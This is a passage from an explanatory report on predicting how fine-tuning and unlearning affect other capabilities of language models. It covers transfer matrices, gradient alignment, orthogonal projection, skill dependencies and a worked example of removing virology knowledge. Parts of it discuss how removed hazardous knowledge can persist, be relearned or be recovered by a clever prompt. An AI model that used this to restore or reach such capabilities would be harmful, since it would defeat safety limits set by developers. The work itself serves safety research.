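where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability of picking a strategy from the given set. Suppose the original model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only B and C work, so it succeeds half the time. If training favours A and B, the chance of success falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 per cent. If it favours B and C, success is certain, and if it favours only A, the model always fails. Similarity to the training problems determines which strategies become common on the new question, but not whether they work there. A similarity score could therefore predict that a task will be affected without predicting whether it will improve.

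Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, predict before fine-tuning how a model's performance will change in other subjects. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to one concept. They put worked solutions from the training set into the model's prompt and note the 100 features that change most. In one test, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most in actual fine-tuning. They then score another field by how strongly its solved examples affect the same features. For three models trained on 817 mathematics problems, this score's correlation with the change in performance across exam subjects was above 0.7. That result was for supervised fine-tuning, and they describe their extension to reinforcement learning as preliminary.

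### Shared components and lost performance

If two tasks rely on the same parts of a network, training on one might damage the other. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), using four models from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Llama 2 7B. They used two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation, which gives 24 ordered pairs of dissimilar tasks.

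To find the parts of a model that matter for a task, the researchers blanked out the key words in the task's inputs and estimated how much the resulting change in each internal connection would affect the answer. They kept the 400 most important connections for each task and counted how many each pair of tasks shared. Then they fine-tuned each model on one task and measured its loss on the other.

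Li and colleagues report that greater overlap went with greater loss in all four models. Their pair-by-pair results are more mixed. The rank correlation is about 0.6 for Qwen2-0.5B and 0.4 for Llama 3.2 1B, but close to zero for GPT-2 Small and about −0.2 for Llama 2 7B, the largest model. After training on one question-answering dataset, Llama 2 7B lost 88 per cent of its performance on a translation dataset, although the two datasets shared only 3.5 per cent of their important connections.

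Li and colleagues also froze the shared components during fine-tuning, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. In all nine configurations they tried, performance on the second task was 2 to 84 per cent better than after ordinary fine-tuning. All nine used the two models in which overlap did correlate with loss. They don't report freezing an equal number of other components, so some of the improvement may come from training less of the network.

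Overlap also didn't show whether training on one task would help or harm another. Pairs of similar tasks, such as two sets of reviews, shared between 8 and 51 per cent of their important connections, about the same range as the dissimilar pairs. Yet training on one task in a similar pair almost always improved the other. This fits Cheng and colleagues' theory, in which shared features transfer an effect between tasks but don't determine whether it helps or harms.

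### A lower score may be a changed habit

A negative entry often reflects a change in how the model answers rather than a lost capability. Huan and colleagues asked their models to write a resignation email. The supervised model's reply departed from the original model's preferred wording in 158 places, many of them words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", compared with 14 for the reinforcement-learning model. The supervised model deliberated over the email as it did over mathematics, although the task didn't require it.

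*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports separate scores for solving mathematics problems and for giving the answers in a required format, such as all lowercase letters. Fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved from 40.6 to 65.0 per cent but lowered the format score from 50.1 to 21.3. A test that accepted only properly formatted answers could have recorded this as a loss of mathematical ability.

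Krishna and colleagues' model trained on MNLI labelled only 5.9 per cent of Flipkart reviews correctly, when guessing among the three labels would have got a third right. A model that had merely forgotten how to recognise sentiment would score about as well as guessing, so this one was probably using the labels wrongly.

A model's score can also rise because training changed its habits, such as how it formats answers. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), supervised training raised a model's score on a mathematics test from 13 to 55 per cent, partly because the original model hadn't followed the answer template. On GSM8K, where the original model already formatted its answers correctly, supervised training made no difference, while reinforcement learning raised the score from 83 to 88 per cent.

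A developer trying to limit a model's capabilities may mistake suppression for removal. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes small models trained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text that no longer used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules deteriorated only after much longer training. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model's recall of old facts can collapse and then recover while it trains only on new ones. In a pretrained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. Real forgetting also occurred in both studies, but later and more slowly.

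Researchers can check which has happened in several ways. One is to let the model try many times. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Gemma solved fewer problems on a planning task at the first attempt, but more when Cheng and colleagues allowed it 1,024 attempts. Another is to bypass the model's written answers. Venugopal and colleagues used a simple regression to predict band gaps from the internal activity of fine-tuned models, and it did at least as well as the models' written answers. *CapTrack* (2026), an evaluation suite for forgetting, scores competence separately from willingness to answer.

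### Reading a forecast from a matrix

Suppose the company that wants a model without virology measures this matrix, in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

| Trained on | Virology test | Biology test | Law test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | +12 | +1 | 0 |
| Biology | +6 | +9 | 0 |
| Law | −1 | −4 | +10 |

Virology training adds 1 point to biology for every 12 it adds to virology, a ratio of 0.08, so removing virology would probably do little damage to biology. Biology training adds 6 points to virology for every 9 it adds to biology, a ratio of 0.67. This suggests that a model that is good at biology would retain some virology or relearn it easily, as one would expect if biology is a prerequisite. Virology and law hardly affect each other, so they look separable in both respects.

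The decision to remove virology depends mostly on the +1, which may not show how much removal would lower the model's biology score. If the model has already learned all the biology it can from virology, more virology papers would add almost nothing to the score, but removing what it learned from the earlier ones could still lower it. The sign of an entry this small could also change with the training method. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared LoRA with training all of a model's weights, the entries had a correlation of 0.83, but only about 67 per cent of them had the same sign.

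The +6 is more convincing because law training did not also raise the virology score. If law training had added 5 points, the test would probably be one that improves after almost any training, like Global-MMLU. The −4 could mean that law and biology conflict, or only that the law model writes paragraphs where the biology test requires a letter. Asking the same questions in another format would help to settle this. The zeros don't prove independence, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

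Like the similarity scores, even an accurate matrix describes only the effects of adding training. Replacing imitation with rewards was enough to reverse the effect of mathematics training on programming, so the company can't assume that its matrix will hold for unlearning. It could test this by unlearning a harmless subject from the same model and checking whether the damage matches the pattern in that subject's row. Both this test and estimating the matrix's entries from gradients would cost far less than training a new model. However, the test would provide evidence only about unlearning, not about a model trained without virology from the start.

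## Comparing gradients between tasks

A company can estimate how virology and biology affect each other by comparing gradients, without fine-tuning any copies of its model. The gradient of a model's loss on some text is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Each number is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and together they give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction in many thousands of small steps, recomputing the gradient at each one. The simplest kind of unlearning instead moves the weights along the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which makes the model worse at predicting that text.

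### What one step does to another task

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss on the target and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on a retained task. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta w$, the retained loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_r \approx g_r \cdot \Delta w$$

The dot product multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. This is a first-order approximation, meaning that it treats the loss as a flat slope and ignores its curvature. A simple unlearning step is $\Delta w = \eta g_t$, where η is a small step size, so

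$$\Delta L_t \approx \eta\,\|g_t\|^2, \qquad \Delta L_r \approx \eta\, g_r \cdot g_t = \eta\,\|g_r\|\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta$$

The target loss always rises. The retained loss rises if the dot product of the two gradients is positive and falls if it is negative. Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so it doesn't depend on their lengths.

Dividing the second change by the first gives the damage per unit of forgetting, $g_r \cdot g_t / \|g_t\|^2$. Because the loss is the logarithm of perplexity, this is the ratio *c* that Su and colleagues use to measure collateral damage, calculated for one step.

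Suppose a model has two weights, with $g_t = (3,1)$ for virology and $g_r = (1,2)$ for biology. The dot product is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, and the cosine is 5/√50, or 0.71. An unlearning step raises the virology loss by 10η and the biology loss by 5η, so *c* is 0.5. If the company removed biology instead, each loss would rise by 5η and *c* would be 1. So *c* can depend on which subject is removed, even though the cosine is the same in both cases.

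The same dot product also helps predict relearning. *How Hard Can It Be?* derives that a step of ordinary training on retained text changes the target loss by about $-\eta\, g_r \cdot g_t$. If the gradients are aligned, further biology training begins to restore virology, at least for one step.

### Conflict helps a capability limit

Most research on gradient alignment comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks together. Conflicting gradients are a problem in that setting, but they help a developer who is trying to limit a capability, because the developer wants the two losses to move in opposite directions.

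| Dot product | When training both tasks | When removing the target |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (aligned) | Each task helps the other | Forgetting harms the retained task |
| Zero | Neither affects the other | Forgetting has no first-order cost |
| Negative (conflicting) | Each task hinders the other | Forgetting improves the retained task |

The term "conflicting gradients" can obscure this reversal. The unlearning paper *MAAT* (2026) calls the forget and retain gradients conflicting when their dot product is positive, because that is when the aims of forgetting and retaining conflict.

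A developer can avoid the first-order damage by removing the part of the forgetting step that points along the retained gradient:

$$g_\perp = g_t - \frac{g_t \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

In the example, this is (3,1) − (1,2) = (2,−1). Its dot product with the biology gradient is zero, so the step does not harm biology to first order. Its dot product with the virology gradient is 5, compared with 10 for the original step, so it achieves half as much forgetting at the same step size. In general, the fraction of forgetting that remains is $1 - \cos^2\theta$, which is 99 per cent for a cosine of 0.1, 75 per cent for 0.5, and 19 per cent for 0.9.

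How closely two tasks' gradients align depends on the model as well as the tasks. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compares networks before and after grokking, a late stage of training in which a network that has memorised its examples starts to generalise to new ones. The correlation between the gradients for the data to be forgotten and the data to be retained was at least 0.99 before grokking and between 0.43 and 0.52 after it. If those correlations are read as cosines, a step that did not harm performance on the retained data would keep at most 2 per cent of the forgetting before grokking and roughly three quarters of it afterwards. Unlearning was also easier in the grokked networks.

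### Many retained skills leave less room

A company that removes virology knowledge from a model wants to keep many other skills. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a training step leaves the loss on every retained text unchanged, to first order, only if the step is at right angles to the gradient of each text's loss. Each additional retained text can therefore rule out another direction for the step.

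Suppose the company in the example also wants to keep chemistry, whose gradient is (1,−1). Its cosine with the virology gradient is only 0.45. The company could protect either biology or chemistry alone and still make the model forget some virology. But the virology gradient is a sum of positive multiples of the biology and chemistry gradients, so any step that raises the virology loss also raises at least one of the other two losses.

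A real network has billions of weights, so a few unrelated gradients would use up almost none of the available directions. The problem arises when the retained gradients can be combined to come close to reproducing the target's. For example, suppose ten subjects have gradients at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.3 with the target. Each would take away 9 per cent of the forgetting, and together they would leave only 10 per cent. No single pair would look alarming, so any forecast that considers retained skills one at a time could underestimate the combined effect.

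Removing the retained directions one after another, as *Interference-Aware Multi-Task Unlearning* (2026) does with three kinds of retained data, doesn't fully solve the problem. In the example, removing biology's direction and then chemistry's leaves (0.5,0.5), which harms biology again because the second removal partly undid the first. Zhou and colleagues instead remove, in one step, everything spanned by the gradients from a small batch of retained text. They also account for the optimiser, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight, so a cosine between raw gradients doesn't exactly describe the actual weight update.

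Adding this projection to an existing unlearning method improved one measure of forgetting by up to 62 per cent and the corresponding measure of retention by 31 per cent. But on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, which are closer to a dangerous capability, Zhou and colleagues report that it lowered accuracy by only 0.36 per cent, with no harm to general knowledge. A step that is harmless to first order can therefore also remove little of the targeted knowledge.

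A developer who removes several capabilities one after another also has to keep later removals from undoing earlier ones. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) therefore projects each new step away from directions associated with the previous forget sets.

### Gradients in multi-task learning

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the projection formula, later used in unlearning, as PCGrad, a way to stop tasks from interfering during joint training. PCGrad changes two tasks' gradients only when their cosine is negative, removing from each the part that opposes the other. A single network trained with PCGrad learned about 70 per cent of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, while the same kind of network trained without it learned fewer than half. On 20 image-classification tasks, PCGrad reached 71 per cent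 accuracy, compared with 67.7 per cent for separately trained networks.

Yu and colleagues argue that conflict alone is not harmful, because the average of two conflicting gradients still points in a direction that lowers the total loss. Conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss is sharply curved. The step then follows the longer gradient, helping that task less than the slope suggested and harming the other task more. Similarly, when a capability is limited, a forecast based on slopes alone will understate the damage if the retained loss curves upward.

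*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) criticises PCGrad for having no clear objective at each step and notes that its convergence guarantee covers only two tasks. PCGrad also works well only if it takes the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right.

Other researchers used gradients to decide which tasks to train together. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, trained one network on all the tasks and regularly tested the effect of a single step. They saved the network's shared weights, took a step on task *i* alone, and measured how far the loss on task *j* fell as a proportion of its previous value:

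$$Z_{i \to j} = 1 - \frac{L_j(\text{after a step on } i)}{L_j(\text{before})}$$

They called this inter-task affinity and averaged it over the training run. If a step on virology lowered the biology loss from 2.00 to 1.98, the affinity for that step would be 0.01.

They then grouped the tasks to maximise affinity and trained a separate network for each group. On five Taskonomy image tasks, this grouping had a 10 per cent lower test loss than one network trained on all five. On nine face attributes, it beat grouping by gradient cosine, while on the Taskonomy tasks the two methods tied. Affinity was also good for picking the best training partner for each face attribute. Accuracy with the chosen partners had a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy with the best possible partners, although for one attribute the chosen partner was the worst available.

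Affinity has a direction, but it is poorly suited to finding prerequisites. To first order, $Z_{i \to j} \approx \eta\, g_i \cdot g_j / L_j$, so swapping the tasks changes only the loss in the denominator. The difference between the two directions therefore depends mostly on which task currently has the higher loss. Fifty and colleagues also caution against reading affinity as "task similarity".

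With hundreds of tasks, even measuring the effects of joint training becomes expensive, since 100 tasks make nearly 5,000 pairs. Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, avoid most of this training with a method called Grad-TAG. It works as follows:

1. Train one model on all the tasks.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's output for every training example, and compress it to a few hundred numbers.
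3. For each combination of tasks, fit a simple logistic regression to the compressed gradients. This estimates the weights that fine-tuning on that combination would have produced.
4. Test the estimated models and use their scores to group the tasks.

The third step works if the model's outputs change almost linearly with its weights. Li, Sharma and Zhang tested this on three kinds of network and found that the linear approximation had an error of at most 3.5 per cent when the weights moved by up to 10 per cent of their total length. For 100 tasks on a social network, they estimated the affinities to within 2.7 per cent using about 3 per cent of the usual computation. For 500 tasks, the error was within 5 per cent and the estimation took 112 GPU-hours, compared with more than 8,000 for full training.

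These error figures make the estimates look more accurate than they are. They are ratios of squared quantities, so 2.7 per cent means a typical error of about 16 per cent of a typical affinity. Affinity here is also the score of a jointly trained model rather than the change one task causes in another, so an estimate could get the general level of the scores right and still miss much of the difference between pairs of tasks.

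The tasks were also unusually alike. In the main experiments they were communities in the same network, or differently worded instructions for the same language problem. Grad-TAG can't simulate a baseline that was never trained on the target task, because it starts from a model trained on every task.

### Tasks measured on different examples

Gradients can differ because the tasks differ or because the examples do. Zhang and Cheng (2026) studied this in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, using networks that predict the properties of molecules. One dataset has 12 toxicity tests applied to the same 7,831 compounds. For all 66 pairs of tests, they compared the gradient cosine with the correlation between the tests' results. The two measures agreed fairly well (r = 0.65). Task2Vec distances had almost no relation to the correlations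 between test results (0.03 for the usual version and −0.08 for a fuller one), but Zhang and Cheng had not adapted Task2Vec to molecules.

They then reduced the share of compounds that each pair of tests had in common:

| Shared compounds | Correlation between gradient cosine and test results |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.53 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.15 |

They conclude that the comparison is unreliable below about 30 per cent overlap and reliable above 40 per cent. We can see why overlap matters in a linear model, where the gradient for one example is the input multiplied by the prediction error. If two tasks use the same inputs, their gradients align when their errors are in the same direction, which depends on the tasks. If the inputs differ, alignment also depends on how similar the inputs are.

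The exact threshold is doubtful. With few shared compounds, the correlation between test results is hard to estimate, and Zhang and Cheng attribute about half of the decline to this difficulty. They tested only molecules and say that the threshold may differ for language.

A company comparing virology papers with biology textbooks has no texts common to both sets, but it can still use the first-order formula, which doesn't assume overlap. If the dot product between the two sets' gradients is positive, a small gradient step that worsens virology will also worsen biology on those texts, whatever the cause. But the company can't conclude that the subjects share a skill. The gradients might align because both sets consist of formal English prose, in which case the damage might disappear when the company tests biology with short questions. It could reduce this problem by asking a virology question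 and a biology question about the same passage.

Zhang and Cheng also tested whether gradient cosines predict the effect of training two toxicity tasks together, which is a more useful outcome to predict than the correlation between test results. The cosines had a correlation of 0.71 with the effect of joint training. Selecting pairs with a cosine of at least 0.1 avoided 77 per cent of the harmful combinations and kept 85 per cent of the helpful ones. This supports using gradients to predict transfer, but not to predict the damage from removal.

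### When harm is unavoidable

The theorem in *How Hard Can It Be?* does concern removal. It considers one step and places three demands on it:

$$g_t \cdot \Delta w \ge Q, \qquad g_r \cdot \Delta w \le 0, \qquad \|\Delta w\| \le R$$

The step must raise the target loss by at least *Q*, must not raise the retained loss, and must be no longer than *R*. Assuming that *some* step of this length can achieve the forgetting, meaning $Q \le R\|g_t\|$, the theorem states that no step meets all three demands if and only if

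$$g_r \cdot g_t > \sqrt{\|g_r\|^2\|g_t\|^2 - \frac{Q^2\|g_r\|^2}{R^2}}$$

When the gradients are aligned, this is the same as $Q > R\|g_t\|\sin\theta$. This inequality has $\sin\theta$ where the earlier example had $1-\cos^2\theta$ because the developer can lengthen the harmless step until it reaches the limit *R*.

With the virology and biology gradients from before and *R* set to 1, a step can achieve at most √10, or 3.16, of forgetting, and at most 2.24 without raising the biology loss. A developer who wants 2 can therefore get it without harming biology. A developer who wants 2.5 must accept a rise of at least 0.28 in the biology loss, which is much less than the 1.25 rise from a step straight along the virology gradient that achieves the same forgetting.

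"Unavoidable" therefore means unavoidable at a given rate of forgetting. Unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction, the developer can always make *Q* small enough that the condition no longer holds. The theorem shows how fast a developer can make a model forget one subject before the other suffers, rather than dividing pairs of subjects into separable and inseparable ones.

The theorem relies on the first-order approximation, and the paper bounds the relative error by half the step size times the largest curvature. For a step size of 0.0001 and a curvature of 200, which is about the highest value seen in networks trained on standard image datasets, the error is at most 1 per cent. The theorem also uses a single average gradient for all the retained data, so a step could satisfy it while harming performance on biology, if enough other subjects improved.

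To test the measure, the researchers trained an image classifier on ten classes, then made it unlearn one. They made the task harder by replacing 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the forget set with images from all the classes. The dot product rose almost linearly with the share replaced (a correlation of 0.99), and every unlearning method they tested did worse as the dot product rose. When the whole forget set was replaced, even their own algorithm, which chooses the least harmful step, reduced performance on the retained data.

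They also unlearned facts from Llama 2 7B. The average dot product was 0.00061 when the retained data included paraphrases of the forget set and 0.00040 when it did not. These experiments show that the measure responds to overlap the researchers deliberately created, but not that it can rank natural pairs, such as virology with immunology and virology with ecology, by how much removing one subject would damage the other.

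### Beyond a single step

In the image experiments, the dot product rose during unlearning, so a measurement taken at the start made the task look easier than it was. This is a problem for a company that wants a forecast before it starts, because it has only that first measurement. The algorithm can adjust because it recomputes the gradients at every step and stops when the condition indicates that harm is unavoidable, although in one case it stopped slightly after retained performance had begun to fall.

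Gradients shift during ordinary training too. Fifty and colleagues saw affinities between face attributes change order partway through training, with no obvious pattern. Doubling the learning rate changed which tasks belonged together. In Zhang and Cheng's networks, the pattern of gradient cosines had a correlation with the final pattern of 0.63 after the first pass through the data and 0.73 after 20 passes.

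Comparing gradients misses the damage caused by curvature. The next term in the approximation estimates it as $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta w^\top H \Delta w$, where *H* describes how the retained loss curves. If a developer moves the weights twice as far in a direction that looks harmless, the forgetting roughly doubles but this damage quadruples. Thorough removal requires a large change to the weights, so the curvature could matter more than the slope.

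The slope can be misleading in a fully trained model. At an exact minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of the target data and of all the retained data must cancel, so they point in opposite directions and their cosine is −1. If virology is a small part of the data, the retained gradient is tiny, and curvature soon outweighs the improvement in other subjects that this cosine would suggest from forgetting virology. Biology alone could still be aligned with virology while the average of all retained subjects opposed it. Large language models usually stop well short of such a minimum, but a company should still compare virology with each adjacent domain separately.

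These problems may help explain why *UPCORE* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found no strong correlation between gradient similarity and the performance lost to unlearning.

Gradients from a finished model are even less informative about data filtering, because a model trained on filtered data never passes through those weights. A developer could instead record the dot products between virology and biology gradients throughout a training run, multiply each by its step size, and add them up. The total would estimate how much the virology texts had contributed to biology performance, but not how much other texts would have made up for their absence.

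## Skills that depend on other skills

One skill can depend on another in ways that transfer matrices and gradient comparisons miss. A model may need general biology before it can learn virology, but a finished model already knows biology, so a little more biology training may hardly change its virology score. After a developer removes a skill, a model may also rebuild it by combining several others that each look unrelated to it when measured alone.

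### Measuring which skills speed up others

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) represents dependence between skills as a graph. Each skill has its own training texts. An edge runs from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of the two needs no more data in total to learn B than a model trained on B alone. This test is demanding because half of the mixture isn't about B. Suppose a model needs 1,000 virology passages to reach a certain loss on virology. If a model trained on equal parts biology and virology reaches the same loss after 900 passages, there is an edge from biology to virology, and 450 biology passages have replaced 550 virology ones.

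Chen and colleagues measured edges in two ways. The thorough way is to train one model on each skill and one on each pair, all for the same number of steps, and compare their losses. This takes 55 training runs for 10 skills and 5,050 for 100. The other way needs less compute: train briefly on each skill and draw an edge from it to every other skill whose loss falls. This amounts to a transfer matrix, so it can show that A helps with B, but not that A's data can replace B's.

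The graphs depended on the dataset and on how the researchers divided it into skills. Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, had 97.4 per cent of possible edges when divided by type of instruction. Natural Instructions, a large set of language tasks, had 42.7 per cent when divided by task category, and a collection of legal texts had 3.9 per cent when divided by source. A company could therefore find nearly all possible edges or very few, depending on how it separates virology from the rest of biology.

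Some skills took much less training to learn when the model also practised related ones. In a puzzle that requires following a chain of variables, practising the first two steps as well as the third reduced the training needed for the third by 35.9 per cent. A model that spent three quarters of its training on related tasks, such as writing questions in English, reached a 4.1 per cent lower loss on writing questions in Spanish than a model trained only on that task.

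But an edge doesn't prove that one skill is necessary for another. In three-digit addition, a model learned to predict the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, although nobody needs the tens digit to work out the ones digit. Similarity between texts was also a poor guide to the skills. When Chen and colleagues grouped the puzzle's examples by embeddings (numerical summaries of the text), they recovered the skills with less than 39 per cent accuracy, compared with 61 per cent when they grouped the examples by how their losses changed during training.

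Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for prerequisites in pretraining, the main stage of training on general text. They tested saved copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on simple tasks and on composites of them, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The composite emerged no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 cases, before one part in 19, and before both in 3. Tasks reached 80 per cent accuracy in a similar order across models (average rank correlation 0.81), so a developer might be able to look for prerequisites in a small or old model.

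This order is weak evidence of dependence, however. A composite task is usually harder than its parts, so a model would tend to learn it later even if it learned each task separately. A better test is to withhold the parts from training and see whether a model can still learn the composite task.

### A skill that networks did not learn alone

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, ran this test on an artificial task. Each input begins with control bits, which select one or more subtasks, followed by task bits. For each subtask, the network must compute the parity of the task bits at certain fixed positions, which it has to learn. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all the selected subtasks' bits together.

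For example, suppose subtask A uses positions 1 and 4, subtask B uses positions 2 and 6, and the task bits are 101011.

| Control bits | Subtasks selected | Positions that count | Bits there | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | 1, 4 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 01 | B | 2, 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 11 | A and B | 1, 2, 4, 6 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

A network that can already solve A and B has an easy way to solve the composite. The answer is 0 if the answers to A and B match and 1 if they differ.

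The main experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks with four positions each, so the composite depended on 16 positions. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on the composite and its four subtasks, and 27 learned the composite. They trained another 40 on the composite alone, with at least as many composite examples, and none learned it.

Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than guessing. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the successful networks computed the four parts in their first hidden layer and combined them in the second. Networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded, which supports this explanation.

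Any similarity score that compares the labels of two tasks at a time would miss this dependence and rate every part as irrelevant. In the example, knowing the answer to A doesn't help predict the answer to the composite, because the answer to B is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The conditional entropy that Tran and colleagues use to compare tasks would therefore be at its maximum. In the main experiment, the answers to all four parts determine the composite's answer exactly, but the answers to only three don't help predict it.

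The same structure would make a capability limit look better to a company than it is. The networks learned the parts before the composite, so leaving the composite out of training would probably not harm the parts. But a network that knows the parts could also learn the composite quickly. The same would be true of virology if it depends on biology in this way.

Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. In real subjects, partial knowledge is also useful, since a model that knows half of virology can answer some virology questions. Prerequisites in these subjects probably shorten training more often than they are necessary for learning.

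### Entanglement that varied with the random seed

Michaud and colleagues also tested whether they could remove one skill from a network that had learned two. They trained networks on two separate groups of three subtasks, each with its own composite. The groups used different task bits, so neither was a prerequisite for the other. The researchers then tried to keep one composite and remove the other by pruning, which means deleting neurons:

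1. Switch off each neuron in turn and measure how much the loss on the wanted skill changes.
2. Delete the neurons that matter least, and retrain briefly on the wanted skill. Delete as many as possible while its accuracy still recovers to 98 per cent.
3. Check whether brief retraining also brings back the unwanted skill.

The retraining was too short for a network to learn a composite from scratch, so any recovery meant that some of the old mechanism had survived. The unwanted skill often partly recovered. How much it recovered varied with the network's width and with the random seed, which sets details such as its starting weights. In some networks, pruning removed the unwanted skill permanently.

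The researchers then trained a network further on the wanted skill, adding a sparsity penalty to its loss:

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Each group *g* contains the weights of one neuron, and the penalty is the sum of the groups' lengths. Two neurons with weights of length 3 and 4 have a penalty of 7, while a single neuron of length 5 has a penalty of only 5, although the sum of the squared weights is 25 in both cases. Training with the penalty therefore tends to concentrate a skill in a few neurons and shrink the weights of the rest toward zero. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning.

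The two skills were equally unrelated in every network, so the subject matter can't explain why some networks were more entangled than others. At least part of the entanglement came from chance differences between training runs, which limits how accurately any forecast based on subject matter can predict it. A company could measure the effect of chance by training several small models with different seeds and removing virology from each. If the damage to biology varied widely, a better training method might avoid much of it. Similar damage in every model would more likely come from the subjects themselves or the architecture.

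The penalty is riskier in a language model, because training only on the wanted skills lets all others decay, including any that people forgot to include. Michaud and colleagues pruned a language model to specialise it in Python code, but didn't measure what it lost elsewhere. Deleting neurons at random and then retraining the model worked about as well as first deleting the neurons that seemed least important for Python, so the model probably had no distinct set of Python neurons to keep.

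*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that hazardous knowledge is partly separate from retained abilities in language models. It identifies directions in a model's internal activity associated with hazardous knowledge and measures their overlap with directions that matter for retained abilities. The overlap ranged from about 0.19 to 0.32 across models and fields, where 0 would mean complete separation. Intervening on eight directions instead of one lowered accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, from about 52 to 41 per cent. Intervening on 16 lowered it by only one more point, to a level well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

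### The argument from dual use and recombination

Better training could remove accidental entanglement but not dependence between the subjects themselves. Some critics conclude that unlearning can't remove dangerous capabilities from a model that remains useful. Their argument has two premises:

1. Nearly every dangerous capability is dual use, so removing all of it also removes something useful.
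2. If a developer removes only the dangerous parts, the model can rebuild them from what it keeps.

If both are true, unlearning either damages useful abilities or leaves the dangerous one within reach.

Many skills are dual-use. Comforting someone in a crisis requires understanding what makes people vulnerable, which would also help a manipulator. Barez and colleagues add that a model's own safeguards may depend on dangerous knowledge. A model that has lost detailed knowledge of security holes may fail to detect one it has written into a user's program.

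However, dual use shows only that removing a skill also removes some good uses, and a company may accept that loss. A company that removes virology already accepts that its model will be of little use to vaccine designers. It mainly needs the model to keep the rest of biology, and virology's good uses don't make immunology depend on it. The loss also varies between fields. Few people need advanced virology, but nearly every programmer needs help finding bugs, so dual use is a more serious objection to limits on hacking than to limits on specialised laboratory work. A developer could also serve specialists separately. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, suggests giving trusted users' models access to a database of dual-use documents.

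Suppose a model knows facts A and B, which together imply C. A developer who wants to stop the model from combining them to work out C has three options. Removing A or B would lose a fact the developer wanted to keep. Weakening the model's reasoning would make it worse at almost everything. Training it not to combine these two facts would avoid both losses, but such a narrow exception is probably hard to train reliably, and a cleverly worded prompt might get around it.

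Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured the side effects of removing enough facts to prevent a model from deducing the one being hidden. They taught four language models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. One of the facts is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. Even after this fact is removed, a model can deduce it if it retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband. The developer has to remove one of these two as well, along with at least one fact from every other set that implies the relationship. Hiding a single relationship could require removing more than ten facts.

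The researchers tried to hide 55 relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. They measured what share of the necessary facts each method removed and what share of the other facts survived. No method averaged 80 per cent on both measures in any of the models. At best, a method that removed at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts left 77 per cent of the others intact. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. When the simplest method removed at least 80 per cent of the necessary facts from the two Llama models, more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts survived, compared with about 60 per cent of the family relationships.

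*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a newer method that searches for and cuts the paths a model could use to infer a removed fact. A more precise method could spare more unrelated facts, but it would still have to remove at least one link from every path.

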